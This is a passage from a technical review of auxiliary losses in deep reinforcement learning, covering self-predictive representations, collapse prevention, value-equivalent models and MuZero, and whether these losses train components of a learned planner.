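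$$q(s,a;\pi,\gamma,r,z)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}r(S_k)+z(S_T)\;\Big|\;S_t=s,\ A_t=a\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the signal to add up, which later work calls the cumulant, and $z$ is an amount added at the end. The agent follows $\pi$ after the first action, and $\gamma(s)$ is now the probability of continuing on arrival in state $s$, which determines the stopping time $T$. For example, setting $r = 1$ and $z = 0$ gives the number of moves left in a game. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the signal can also be the observation itself, so that the GVF predicts future observations over several time scales.

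GVFs can express a transition function. If the sum stops after one step and $r$ is 1 in state $s'$ and 0 elsewhere, then $q(s,a)$ equals $P(s'\mid s,a)$. Whether a GVF loss trains anything like a transition function therefore depends on the signal, the stopping point and the actions it assumes. Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* that many existing auxiliary losses fit this framework. The table describes the main ones in these terms.

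| Loss | Signal | How far ahead | Actions assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Reward | Many steps, discounted | The agent's own policy |
| Reward prediction | Reward | One step | The agent's own policy |
| Multi-horizon value prediction | Reward | Several horizons at once | The agent's own policy |
| Terminal prediction | 1 per step | To the end of the episode | The agent's own policy |
| Pixel control | Change in one part of the image | Many steps, discounted | A given first action, then those that change that part most |
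| Random action-conditional prediction | Change in random image features | One step or more | Mostly given sequences of actions, then the agent's policy |

Multi-horizon value prediction amounts to training several critics with different discount factors. Zheng and colleagues used ten, with horizons from 1 to about 100 steps. Comparing the critics' estimates gives some idea of when rewards will arrive, which cannot be inferred from a single value. The estimates give a planner a more detailed evaluation but no way to predict what a different action would lead to.

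### Random predictions can train a state encoding

Zheng and colleagues tested how much a trunk can learn from predictions unrelated to reward. An agent moved at random in an empty 7 by 7 room with a reward at one square in the top row. The network had to estimate the value of every square, but its trunk learned only from predictions about bumping into walls. When the network predicted the discounted number of future bumps, its value estimates were poor, because symmetrical squares have the same number and the trunk didn't learn to tell them apart. When it predicted the bumps for every sequence of up to three moves, the trunk did learn to tell them apart, and the value estimates were as accurate as those of a network that had learned from reward throughout.

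The main experiments replaced bumps with random signals. For Atari games, the researchers divided the screen into 16 patches, applied a random linear function to each, and recorded how much the results changed from step to step. A head predicted these changes for random sequences of up to eight actions. With 18 available actions, this produced 2,320 predictions at every step.

The researchers then blocked the gradient from the actor-critic loss to the trunk. Reward still trained the policy and value heads, but the trunk learned only from the random predictions. Across 49 Atari games, these agents outscored an ordinary actor-critic agent that used reward to train the whole network. On 12 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, they matched its final score. With the gradient blocked, neither agents trained on pixel control nor those trained on multi-horizon value prediction outscored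 the ordinary agent on Atari.

A loss that doesn't include reward can still produce a good state encoding and a higher return. The higher return is not evidence that the Atari agents were learning to plan, because they had no built-in loop for reusing a transition function and their policy head received only the latent state, not the predictions.

These agents may still have been learning a kind of model, since predicting what follows from eight particular actions requires knowledge of the environment's dynamics. The details of the experiment fit this reading. In six Atari games, predictions that ignored the actions did consistently worse, and predictions only one step ahead did worst of all. But the empty room suggests a simpler explanation, that longer and more specific predictions force the trunk to distinguish more states. A higher return is consistent with both explanations, so only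 examining the inside of the network could decide between them. Even if the network has learned the dynamics, it may encode them as answers to thousands of fixed questions and not as a function it can apply repeatedly.

Auxiliary losses can also raise the return for reasons unrelated to what they predict. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that their benefits seem to go beyond the information in the prediction targets, and cites research on two possible reasons. The losses may reduce overfitting, and they may prevent representation collapse, in which the network can no longer tell different situations apart.

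Terminal prediction may help an agent even when it requires little foresight. In *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019) trained a head to estimate how close the agent was to the end of an episode. Their first target was the fraction of the current episode that had passed, which a network can predict only by anticipating when the episode will end. This gave no significant improvement. They then divided the number of steps so far by the average length of the last 100 episodes. A network can fit this target just by tracking elapsed time, yet using it improved results in two Atari games, a walking task and the bomb-laying game Pommerman. The comparison between the two targets is informal.

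In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained agents with one of nine auxiliary losses to reach a goal in a maze. They then froze the trunk and had a new agent use it to learn the way to other goals. With ReLU, the standard activation function, many of the auxiliary losses gave no advantage over learning from scratch. Switching to an activation function that keeps most features at zero made more difference than any auxiliary loss.

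### Choosing the weight, the data and the attachment point

For terminal prediction, Kartal and colleagues tried four weights on the Atari games Pong and Breakout, with three runs each. A weight of 1 slowed learning of the main task, 0.25 made the results more variable, and they settled on 0.5. The right weight also varies between environments. For pixel control, Jaderberg and colleagues used weights between 0.01 and 0.1 in Labyrinth but between 0.0001 and 0.01 on Atari, where the amount of pixel change differs greatly between games.

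In some environments, the best weight for an auxiliary loss may be zero. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a loss for predicting the next latent state was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper conjectures that the loss helps when rewards carry little information and interferes when they already give a clear direction. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly observes that the trunk tends to capture only what predicts the return when rewards are sparse, which is when an auxiliary loss can help most.

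The choice of training data affects whether a planner could use the head's output. UNREAL rebalances the data so that 50% of training examples bring a reward. If only 1% of steps normally do, this multiplies the odds of a reward by 99, so the head will assign a probability of about 92% to a reward whose real probability is 10%. The features may still be good, but a planner that relied on the output would pursue unlikely rewards. Kartal and colleagues also object that the right rebalancing depends on how often each game gives rewards. For value prediction, the risk comes from replay, because old data reflect the returns of an earlier policy. UNREAL limits this by storing only recent steps.

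Where a prediction head attaches to the network determines which layers its loss can train. Jaderberg and colleagues attached the reward head to the convolutional layers to keep the task simple, so its gradient never reaches the LSTM. In a maze where the agent has to remember the goal's location, this loss can teach the network to recognise the goal on sight but can't train the memory needed to return to it. Giving the critic a separate trunk has a similar drawback, because the policy can't use what value prediction teaches that trunk about the environment's dynamics.

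## Next-state prediction: which parts it trains

A next-state prediction loss trains a transition function directly, unlike reward and value prediction losses. It also trains the state encoding, because the prediction starts from the latent state. Whether a planner could use the transition function depends on the prediction target, whether the prediction takes the action into account, and where in the network the function ends up.

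### Pixels, contrasts and latent states

The most direct approach predicts the next image pixel by pixel. The target is the actual next image, so the network can't make the task easier by changing its own features. But as with image reconstruction, the loss includes pixels unrelated to reward, and predicting whole images takes a lot of computation. SimPLe, an agent that learned a pixel-level model of Atari games and trained inside it, needed several weeks of training, according to *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020).

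In contrastive prediction, the network only has to recognise the real future among alternatives. Ye, Batra and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation*, used this loss to train a simulated robot to reach given coordinates in unfamiliar houses. A prediction module receives the robot's latent state and its next few actions. A classifier receives the module's output and the features of a camera view, and predicts whether the view is the one the robot had after those actions or one from another time or trajectory. A network that gives every view the same features can't tell these cases apart, so the loss forces the features to differ.

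However, if the alternatives mostly come from other houses, the network may recognise the real view by the wallpaper without learning what the agent's actions do. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that contrastive losses may also need very large batches of examples to supply enough alternatives.

In the third approach, latent self-prediction, the network predicts its own next latent state, without predicting pixels or comparing alternatives. The latent state can leave out parts of the image that don't matter. The output also has roughly the form that a planning loop needs, since the transition function can take a predicted latent state as its next input. The drawback is that the network produces both the prediction and the target it is trained to match.

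### How self-prediction collapses, and what prevents it

Let $\phi$ be the encoder, which turns a state into a latent state, and $h$ the transition function. The simplest self-prediction loss is

$$L(\phi,h)=\mathbb{E}\big[\|h(\phi(s_t),a_t)-\phi(s_{t+1})\|^2\big]$$

If the encoder gives every state the same latent vector and $h$ always outputs that vector, the loss is zero and the latent state contains no information. This is called representational collapse. Training can also move towards it gradually, because making all latent vectors and predictions ten times smaller reduces the loss by a factor of 100 without improving the predictions. The critic also learns from its own estimates, but its target includes real rewards, so a constant estimate is usually wrong.

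The standard remedy is to adjust only the prediction and treat the target as a fixed number:

$$L(\phi,h)=\mathbb{E}\big[\|h(\phi(s_t),a_t)-\mathrm{sg}(\bar\phi(s_{t+1}))\|^2\big],\qquad \bar\theta\leftarrow\tau\bar\theta+(1-\tau)\theta$$

Here sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that no gradient flows through the target. The target network $\bar\phi$ is a copy of the encoder whose parameters $\bar\theta$ are a moving average of the encoder's parameters $\theta$. With $\tau=0.99$, the average covers roughly the last 100 updates. With $\tau=0$, the target network is identical to the encoder and only the stop-gradient remains.

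The constant solution still has zero loss, so the remedy must work by keeping training from reaching it. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves that the remedy does this in a simplified setting without actions. Each state is a one-hot vector $x$, the encoder is a matrix $\Phi$ that produces the latent state $\Phi^\top x$, and the transition function is a matrix $H$. If $y$ is the next state, the prediction error is $e=H^\top\Phi^\top x-\Phi^\top y$.

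Suppose that $H$ is always the best possible matrix for the current encoder. As in any least-squares fit, the errors are then uncorrelated with the inputs, so $\mathbb{E}[\Phi^\top x\,e^\top]=0$. With a stop-gradient and very small training steps, the encoder changes at the rate $\dot\Phi=-2\,\mathbb{E}[x\,e^\top]H^\top$. Multiplying by $\Phi^\top$ gives

$$\Phi^\top\dot\Phi=-2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi^\top x\,e^\top]\,H^\top=0$$

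$\Phi^\top\Phi$ therefore never changes. This matrix determines the lengths of the features and the angles between them, so features that start out different can't merge, and none can shrink to zero.

The proof relies on both the stop-gradient and a well-fitted transition function. Tang and colleagues trained encoders with two features in 100 random environments, and removing the stop-gradient or adding noise to $H$ made the features begin to merge. In *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024), Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models and find that it holds for both target networks and a plain stop-gradient. Real networks meet the conditions only approximately. The transition function is usually much smaller than the encoder, which helps it stay well fitted as the encoder changes, but Tang and colleagues still saw partial collapse with realistic step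 sizes.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested the stop-gradient remedy in a full-sized agent. Their method, Self-Predictive Representations (SPR), adds latent self-prediction to Rainbow, a model-free agent that estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. They trained it on 26 Atari games for 100,000 steps each, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human expert scores 1, SPR had a median score of 0.415, against 0.346 for the same agent without the self-prediction loss. With the loss but no stop-gradient, the median was 0.278, lower than without the loss.

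SPR also compares the two vectors by cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions, so shrinking them doesn't reduce the loss. When Schwarzer and colleagues used the squared distance instead, the median score fell to 0.040, little better than random play.

Other losses can help prevent collapse. DeepMDP, an earlier agent with a latent transition function, had no target network and relied on reconstructing its observations. SPR worked well with $\tau=0$ when the researchers applied random shifts and colour changes to the images. They suspect that the value loss helped by forcing the encoder to distinguish states. If so, collapse is more likely when rewards are rare.

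### Predictions with and without the action

A transition function can leave out the action and predict what usually happens next under the agent's policy. Tang and colleagues analysed this policy-averaged form in most detail. If the latent state has as many features as there are states, the best transition function is the averaged transition matrix $P_\pi$. With fewer features, training tends to keep the main patterns in that matrix, at least when $P_\pi$ is symmetric, meaning that moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back.

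A planner can't use a model that averages over actions to choose between them, because the average hides what each action does. An action-conditioned model predicts a separate result for each action, so the critic can rank the actions. In the theory of Tang and colleagues, this amounts to learning a separate matrix for each action, which describes what would happen if the agent took that action in every state.

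A transition function that receives the action as an input may not learn to use it. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the network can infer the action from the state, so the loss has the same minimum with or without the action input. For the network to learn to use the action, the agent must sometimes try different actions in similar states.

Some losses fall between the two forms. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, which describes an agent called REPPO, encodes the state and the action together and minimises

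$$L_{\text{aux}}=\big|f_p(\phi(s_t,a_t))-\phi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big|^2$$

where $f_p$ is the transition function and $a_{t+1}$ is the action that the agent's own policy chose next. The form of this loss comes from earlier work that includes SPR and *When Does Self-Prediction Help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024). A planner could use this model to compare first actions. But $f_p$ has no input for a new action, so every later step assumes that the agent returns to its usual policy. This is enough for one-step lookahead, but not for finding a sequence of unusual moves.

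### Predicting several steps ahead

SPR trains its transition function on sequences of five steps. It encodes only the first state and then applies the same function repeatedly:

$$\hat z_t=\phi(s_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+k+1}=h(\hat z_{t+k},a_{t+k})$$

The loss sums the errors at all five steps, so the transition function learns to predict from its own outputs, as it would have to in a planning loop. But training uses only action sequences that the agent took, and never involves comparing two sequences from the same state.

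Schwarzer and colleagues varied the number of steps while keeping the random image changes. The scores are averages over ten runs for each game.

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| No self-prediction | 0.480 | 0.346 |
| Matching two altered copies of the same image | 0.507 | 0.271 |
| Predicting one step ahead | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| Predicting up to five steps ahead | 0.704 | 0.415 |

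Only the five-step version beat the agent without self-prediction on both mean and median score. The medians are less reliable because a few games determine them. With scores scaled by those of another Atari agent instead, one-step prediction also beat no self-prediction on both measures. On average, the gains levelled off at about five steps, although scores in some games kept improving with more.

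Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in navigation. They trained the robot in 72 simulated houses and tested it in 14 others, with four runs of 40 million camera frames for each version. They scored it 1 for reaching the goal by the shortest path and less for detours or failure. Without an auxiliary loss, the robot scored 0.545. Contrastive prediction raised this to 0.628 when the robot predicted one step ahead, 0.658 for up to four steps and 0.663 for up to 16. After 19 million frames, the 16-step version matched the score that the robot without the loss reached after 40 million.

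All the versions with an auxiliary loss learned slightly more slowly than the ordinary robot at first, but overtook it by about 5 million frames. Ye and colleagues suggest that prediction interferes with learning from the first rare successes, and that better features don't help until the robot has learned that reaching the goal brings a reward. The loss therefore trained prediction when reward alone would not have favoured it, as an auxiliary loss must if it is to build a model before planning is useful. The early slowdown was larger when the researchers attached several prediction losses to the same recurrent layer.

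Predicting more steps ahead can make the encoding less detailed. For policy-averaged prediction, Tang and colleagues show that predicting $n$ steps ahead amounts to learning the main patterns of $(P_\pi)^n$, which has the same eigenvectors as $P_\pi$ but with each eigenvalue raised to the power $n$. Over eight steps, the eigenvalue of a slowly changing pattern falls from 0.9 to 0.43, and that of a faster one falls from 0.5 to 0.004. The faster pattern then has almost no effect on the loss. In Sokoban, the encoding might keep the layout of the walls but lose the player's position.

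Sokoban has no randomness, so the starting position and the next eight moves determine the position afterwards. When the network is given those moves, it needs the player's exact starting square to predict that position accurately. Long predictions are useful to a planner only if the network is given the actions they assume.

### Where the transition function sits

An agent might not use its trained transition function when it acts. SPR computes its value estimates directly from the encoder's output. Its transition function is a small convolutional network that this computation doesn't use, and only the prediction loss trains it. Schwarzer and colleagues mention planning with it as future work.

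The same is true of agents with a memory. Ye and colleagues use one recurrent layer to combine the robot's past observations for the policy, and a second to make predictions from that memory and a list of actions. BYOL-RL, the agent Tang and colleagues based their large experiments on, works the same way. In both, the second layer is the transition function, and the policy never uses its output.

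A prediction head can still change the features available to the policy, because its gradient reaches the trunk. How much of the transition function the trunk learns probably depends on how powerful the head is. Suppose a Sokoban network has to predict the result of pushing a box to the right. If the trunk encodes only the positions of the walls and boxes, the head must compute whether the push will succeed. If the head is too simple for that, the trunk has to encode something like "this box can move right", and the policy can use that feature too. A powerful head computes this itself, so the trunk provides fewer such features to the policy. A small head is therefore preferable when the policy is meant to use this knowledge, and it also helps to prevent collapse.

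SPR provides some evidence that it matters where the prediction loss attaches to the network. SPR passes its predictions and targets through the first layer of the value head, or a delayed copy of it, before comparing them. The loss therefore trains a layer the agent uses to choose actions. Without this step, the loss could train only the convolutional encoder, which has about 80,000 of the network's three to four million parameters, and the median score fell from 0.415 to 0.171. However, the comparison also removed another small prediction layer. Schwarzer and colleagues offer a second explanation for the drop, that the early layers suffer when the loss forces them to ignore the random changes to the images.

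Sharing the value head's first layer could also help a planner evaluate predicted states, because training makes that layer's outputs similar for predicted and real latent states. The match is incomplete because SPR compares only the directions of these vectors, and does so after passing the prediction through another linear layer.

In REPPO, the actor and critic are separate networks, and the transition function's prediction loss trains only the critic. The loss can still improve the policy during training, because the actor learns by shifting its actions toward those the critic gives higher values. This effect can make the loss crucial in some environments, but the actor still has no model it could plan with.

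In a set of simulated control tasks, removing REPPO's prediction loss hurt performance more clearly when each round of updates used 32,768 steps of experience than when it used 131,072. One possible explanation is that prediction partly replaces experience the critic would otherwise need, which would not require any planning.

For a learned planner, the transition function would be most useful in the recurrent core, the part of the trunk that updates the latent state from step to step. Training could make the core predict the next latent state before it receives the next observation, so that the same weights are used for both prediction and acting. SPR, REPPO and the navigation robots don't do this. Prediction is less necessary in an ordinary recurrent core, because it receives a new observation at every step. To plan, the core would have to run several times without new observations, using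 actions that the agent is only considering.

| Where the transition function sits | Example | What the policy can use when it acts | What a learned planner still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head on a shared encoder | SPR | Features from which the next state is easy to predict | A transition function on the path to action, a loop and a comparison |
| Second recurrent layer, attached to the memory | Ye and colleagues' robot, BYOL-RL | A memory that contains what prediction needs | The same parts |
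| Critic with a separate actor | REPPO | Nothing from the loss | All the parts, except what reward teaches the actor |
| Recurrent core | The Sokoban network, which learned its transition function without this loss | The transition function itself | In general, a way to try and compare candidate actions |
| Separate module called by a built-in search | MuZero | The result of the search | Nothing, because the designers supplied the loop |

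Learning a transition function in a separate head makes planning easier to learn, but the policy's part of the network still has to learn its own version of that function. The deadlock between learning a model and learning to use it can therefore remain even when the head predicts perfectly. The trunk's features may make the policy's version much easier to learn, which would be the loss's main contribution.

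A higher score isn't evidence that this has happened. Ye and colleagues gave one robot five parallel recurrent layers with a shared visual encoder, and prediction losses for up to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. In one version, the policy could read only the layer with the one-step loss, so the four longer predictions could affect its actions only by improving the visual features. That version still scored 0.698, compared with 0.628 for a robot with the one-step loss alone. A version that learned how much to use each layer scored 0.695. Better visual features were therefore enough to produce the whole final gain from the longer predictions.

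### Distracting and unpredictable observations

Some of what an agent observes can't be predicted. If a screen in a room shows random static, a network trained with a pixel loss can do no better than predict the static's average brightness. The remaining error can keep the loss high even if the network has learned everything that matters, and each batch pushes the network's parameters in a slightly different random direction.

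Latent self-prediction handles static better, because the encoder can leave it out of the target. But its objective doesn't measure whether something predictable is also useful. Suppose a room contains three things, each with two states that change independently of the others: a lamp that switches on or off in 2% of steps, a box that moves on or off its target in 20%, and a patch of static that changes at random, so in 50%. Only the box affects the reward. A two-state pattern that switches with probability $q$ has the eigenvalue $1-2q$, which gives 0.96 for the lamp, 0.6 for the box and 0 for the static. In the symmetric case that Tang and colleagues analysed, training favours features with a high squared eigenvalue, which is 0.92 for the lamp, 0.36 for the box and 0 for the static. If the latent state has room for only one of the three, self-prediction therefore favours the lamp.

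The same preference can remove important information. If an enemy appears at a door at random, its past position doesn't help predict its next one, so self-prediction does little to make the encoder represent the enemy, even though the policy needs to know whether it is there now. Reward and value losses encourage the encoder to keep that information. Echchahed and Castro recommend combining reward prediction with a latent model for this purpose, and add that reward prediction is most useful when rewards aren't sparse. Sparse rewards provide less guidance about what to keep, which leaves self-prediction with more influence on the encoder.

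Contrastive prediction has a related weakness. A slow distraction such as the lamp can help the classifier recognise the real future among views from other times, so the network may use its capacity to represent the lamp. But the task doesn't require a complete prediction. A robot about to turn a corner in an unfamiliar house can't predict exactly what it will see, but it may still be able to rule out most alternatives.

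Randomness in the environment also causes a problem for planning. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a transition function trained on squared error learns to predict the midpoint between their latent vectors, which may not correspond to any real state. The critic's estimate for that midpoint equals the average value of the two outcomes only if the estimate is a linear function of the latent state. Otherwise, a planner could choose an action because the critic assigns a high value to a state that can never occur. A model that represents several possible outcomes avoids this, but the losses in SPR and REPPO train the network to make one prediction for each input.

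## Value-equivalent models: which parts they train

The loss in a value-equivalent model trains the transition function only through the rewards and values that follow from its predictions. This works because a single predicted state can stand in for two possible outcomes without causing planning errors, as long as it has the right value. A network can therefore learn a model that is good enough for planning but wrong about much of what happens in the environment.

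### What value equivalence requires

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) treats the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as an operation, $\mathcal T_\pi$. This operation takes any function $v$ that gives each state a number and returns the updated function $\mathcal T_\pi v$.

A model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, so it defines its own version of the operation, $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ if

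$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal V$$

Suppose state A leads to B or C with probability one half each and no reward, whatever the agent does. Let $v(B)=0$ and $v(C)=10$, so the correct update for A is 5, before discounting. A model that always sends A to a state D with $v(D)=5$ gives the same update. It is value equivalent for $v$, even though A never leads to D in the real environment. Now let $w(B)=4$ and $w(C)=w(D)=0$. The correct update is 2 but the model gives 0, so it is not value equivalent for $w$.

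Let $p_B$, $p_C$ and $p_D$ be the probabilities that a model gives to the three states after A. To agree on $v$, the model needs $10p_C+5p_D=5$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, $p_B=p_C$ and $p_D=1-2p_C$. Any $p_C$ between 0 and one half satisfies this, so $v$ alone allows a range of models, from one that always predicts D to the true one. Agreement on $w$ adds the condition $4p_B=2$, and only the true probabilities satisfy both.

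The same thing happens in larger environments. Adding a policy or a function can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and the true model always stays in it. If the sets contain every policy and every function, no other model is left. Grimm and colleagues also bound how fast the set shrinks when the rewards are known. With $m$ policies and $k$ functions, none of them redundant, its dimension (roughly, how many transition probabilities can still vary freely) is at most

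$$|S|\big(|S||A|-mk\big)$$

With 10 states and 4 actions, an unrestricted transition function has 360 free probabilities. Requiring value equivalence for four policies and five functions leaves at most 200 free, and with the same policies and ten functions, none are free. But with one policy and ten functions, the bound is 300, because a single policy constrains only the average of the transition probabilities over its own actions.

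A model that is only partly right may be useful because a network has limited capacity, and predicting next states accurately may use it up on irrelevant detail. Grimm and colleagues tested this in small tasks such as navigating four connected rooms and catching a falling object. They limited the complexity of the transition function, fitted it to data from random play, and then planned with it. Value-equivalent models led to better policies than models fitted to predict the next state, especially under the tightest limits. However, the researchers chose the policies and functions themselves, while an agent in training has only the policies it has followed and the value estimates it has learned.

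### Proper value equivalence

Agreement on every function is too much to ask, because the model then has to reproduce everything, including static on a screen. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax the requirement by comparing the results of $k$ updates in a row instead of one. As $k$ grows, the starting function matters less and less. In the limit both sides become the value function of the policy, and the requirement is simply

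$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi$$

where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ according to the model. There are no functions left to choose, and many different models can meet the requirement even if $\Pi$ contains every policy. In the room with a lamp, a box and a patch of static, where only the box affects the reward, a properly value-equivalent model has to get the box right but can switch the lamp on and off in any way at all. Latent self-prediction had the opposite preference. Grimm and colleagues give an example from the four-rooms task, a model in which the agent often moves diagonally. The real environment doesn't allow this, yet the model gives every policy its correct value.

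A model that is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies is sufficient for planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the environment. The guarantee fails if even one policy is missing from the set, because that policy might be the only optimal one and the model could undervalue it.

The guarantee also covers only one reward. In the example of states A to D, suppose that $v$ gives the values for the task the agent trains on, that nothing the agent does after A changes those values, and that $w$ gives the values for a second task. Proper value equivalence never involves $w$, because $w$ isn't the value of any policy under the first reward. The model that sends A to D therefore passes the test perfectly, but a planner that used it for the second task would treat A as worthless.

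### Networks with a built-in planning structure

Several networks learned models of this kind before anyone had defined value equivalence. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe the main ones:

- The predictron steps a latent state forward several times and adds up the predicted rewards to estimate a value. It takes no actions as inputs, so it can evaluate a situation but can't compare choices.
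- Value iteration networks contain convolutional layers that repeat a Bellman update over a small learned model of the environment.
- Value prediction networks take real actions as inputs. They learn to predict the rewards and values along action sequences that a simple lookahead search has chosen.

In TreeQN, as in value iteration networks, the action depends on the output of the planning layers, so errors in the value estimates train the transition function from the first update. This corresponds to fixing the gate $g$ open in the earlier illustration. The network can't act without its model, so there is no deadlock between learning the model and learning to use it.

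This doesn't guarantee that the layers labelled as a model learn to work as a model. Training rewards them for helping to produce good values and actions, and they may do that as ordinary extra layers. Grimm and colleagues interpreted these networks as learning value-equivalent models in their 2020 paper, but called the interpretation a conjecture.

### How MuZero trains its model

MuZero combines a model of this kind with a much stronger search. In the notation used for next-state prediction, an encoder $\phi$ turns the observations so far into a latent state $\hat z^0$. The transition function $h$ then takes in one action at a time and outputs a reward and the next latent state. A third network, $f$, reads each latent state and outputs a policy $\hat p$ and a value $\hat v$:

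$$\hat z^0=\phi(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (\hat r^k,\hat z^k)=h(\hat z^{k-1},a_{t+k-1}),\qquad (\hat p^k,\hat v^k)=f(\hat z^k)$$

For each training example, MuZero takes a stretch of stored experience, encodes its first situation, and applies $h$ with the next $K=5$ actions that the agent really took. It compares the outputs at every step with three targets:

$$L=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^r(r_{t+k-1},\hat r^k)+\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^v(\hat G_{t+k},\hat v^k)+\ell^p(\pi^{\text{search}}_{t+k},\hat p^k)\Big]+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

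The first target is the reward the agent received. The value target $\hat G$ is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the sum of the next $n$ rewards plus the search's value estimate for the state that follows them. The policy target $\pi^{\text{search}}$ is the fraction of search visits that went to each action. The last term keeps the parameters small. No term compares $\hat z^k$ with the encoding of the situation that actually followed, so the latent states can take any form that yields the right rewards, values and policies.

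This loss trains more parts of a planner than any loss in the previous two sections. The transition function receives the action and learns to predict from its own outputs. The loss also trains the reward, value and policy outputs on predicted latent states, so MuZero's value estimates stay meaningful on those states, at least for the first five steps.

The designers wrote the search themselves. It is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible futures over many simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari. A simulation starts from the current latent state and repeatedly picks the action with the highest

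$$Q(z,a)+c\,\hat p(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

until it reaches an action that the search hasn't tried in that state. There the search applies $h$ once, adds the new state to the tree, and uses its predicted value to update the averages along the path. $Q$ is the average result of the simulations that went through an action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $N$ is their number. In the settings of Schrittwieser and colleagues, the factor $c$ stays between 1.25 and 1.29. After the last simulation, MuZero samples its action according to the visit counts.

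The second term makes the search depend heavily on $\hat p$, which He and colleagues call the policy prior. Suppose that 45 of the first 49 simulations in a search have tried an action with a prior probability of 0.9. The search now adds a bonus of 1.25 × 0.9 × 7 / 46, or about 0.17, to that action's average result. An untried action with a prior probability of 0.01 has a bonus of about 0.09. Unless the favoured action's average result is very poor, an Atari search will end without testing the unlikely action. In training, MuZero adds noise to the prior for the current state to make such omissions less common.

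No gradient passes through the search, which affects the network only by choosing the agent's actions and supplying training targets. The policy output learns to predict which actions the search would select, so it supplies better candidate actions for later searches.

MuZero matched its predecessor, AlphaZero, in Go, chess and shogi, even though AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero had to learn them. It also set a new record on 57 Atari games, but how much of its score depends on search is a separate question. These results show that a loss based on rewards, values and policies can train a transition function that a good search can use. They are not evidence that training would produce a search loop, because people wrote MuZero's.

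### Is MuZero's model value equivalent?

*Proper Value Equivalence* offers a partial yes. For a simplified version of MuZero's loss, and assuming that the errors in the value estimates are fairly evenly spread, Grimm and colleagues prove that

$$C\cdot\mathbb E[L]\ge\big\|v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal T}^K_\pi v_\pi\big\|^2$$

for some constant $C$. If the loss goes to zero, the model becomes properly value equivalent for $\pi$, the policy that collected the data. But the guarantee of optimal planning needs every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by storing past policies with their value functions and adding a value loss for them. This gave a small improvement in the median score on the Atari games.

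Textbooks still use the label freely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes MuZero's model as value-equivalent because training makes its predictions match observed rewards, value targets and the policies that search produces. That is the aim of the training, and He and colleagues made the most detailed empirical study of whether MuZero achieves it.

They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole for 100,000 steps, 30 on Lunar Lander for a million, and 20 on Breakout for 500,000. All three environments are deterministic, so chance events can't explain the model's errors. For a state and a sequence of $H$ actions, the researchers measured

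$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\hat r_{t+k}\Big|$$

where $r$ is the reward in the real environment and $\hat r$ is the reward according to the model. The value output plays no part in this measure, so it isolates the transition function and the reward prediction.

The easiest test used the model to evaluate the agent's own policy over no more steps than the model was unrolled for in training (10, 10 and 5 in the three environments). Errors still grew with the number of steps, so the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

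He and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on rarely chosen actions by running every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. The loss seemed to become clearer as training went on, possibly because the policy had become more deterministic.

The most informative test for a planner used models and policies from different stages of the same agent's training. Each model was most accurate when evaluating the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies the agent learned later. Such a model may not assign a better policy a higher value, in which case searching it more thoroughly doesn't help. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the test covered only five steps there.

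The search that failed in Lunar Lander and Breakout ran without the policy prior or the value output to guide it. He and colleagues also ran the search with the prior, and tested both versions in a perfect simulator. With the prior and enough simulations, search in the learned model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search in the perfect simulator did. In Breakout, it never improved on the prior alone.

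In a perfect simulator, a prior mostly saves time, so its advantage should fade as the number of simulations grows. With the learned model, the advantage didn't fade quickly, which fits the prior's other role of keeping the search where the model is accurate. He et al. checked this role in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps and found that the search's simulated futures had smaller value errors with the prior than without it.

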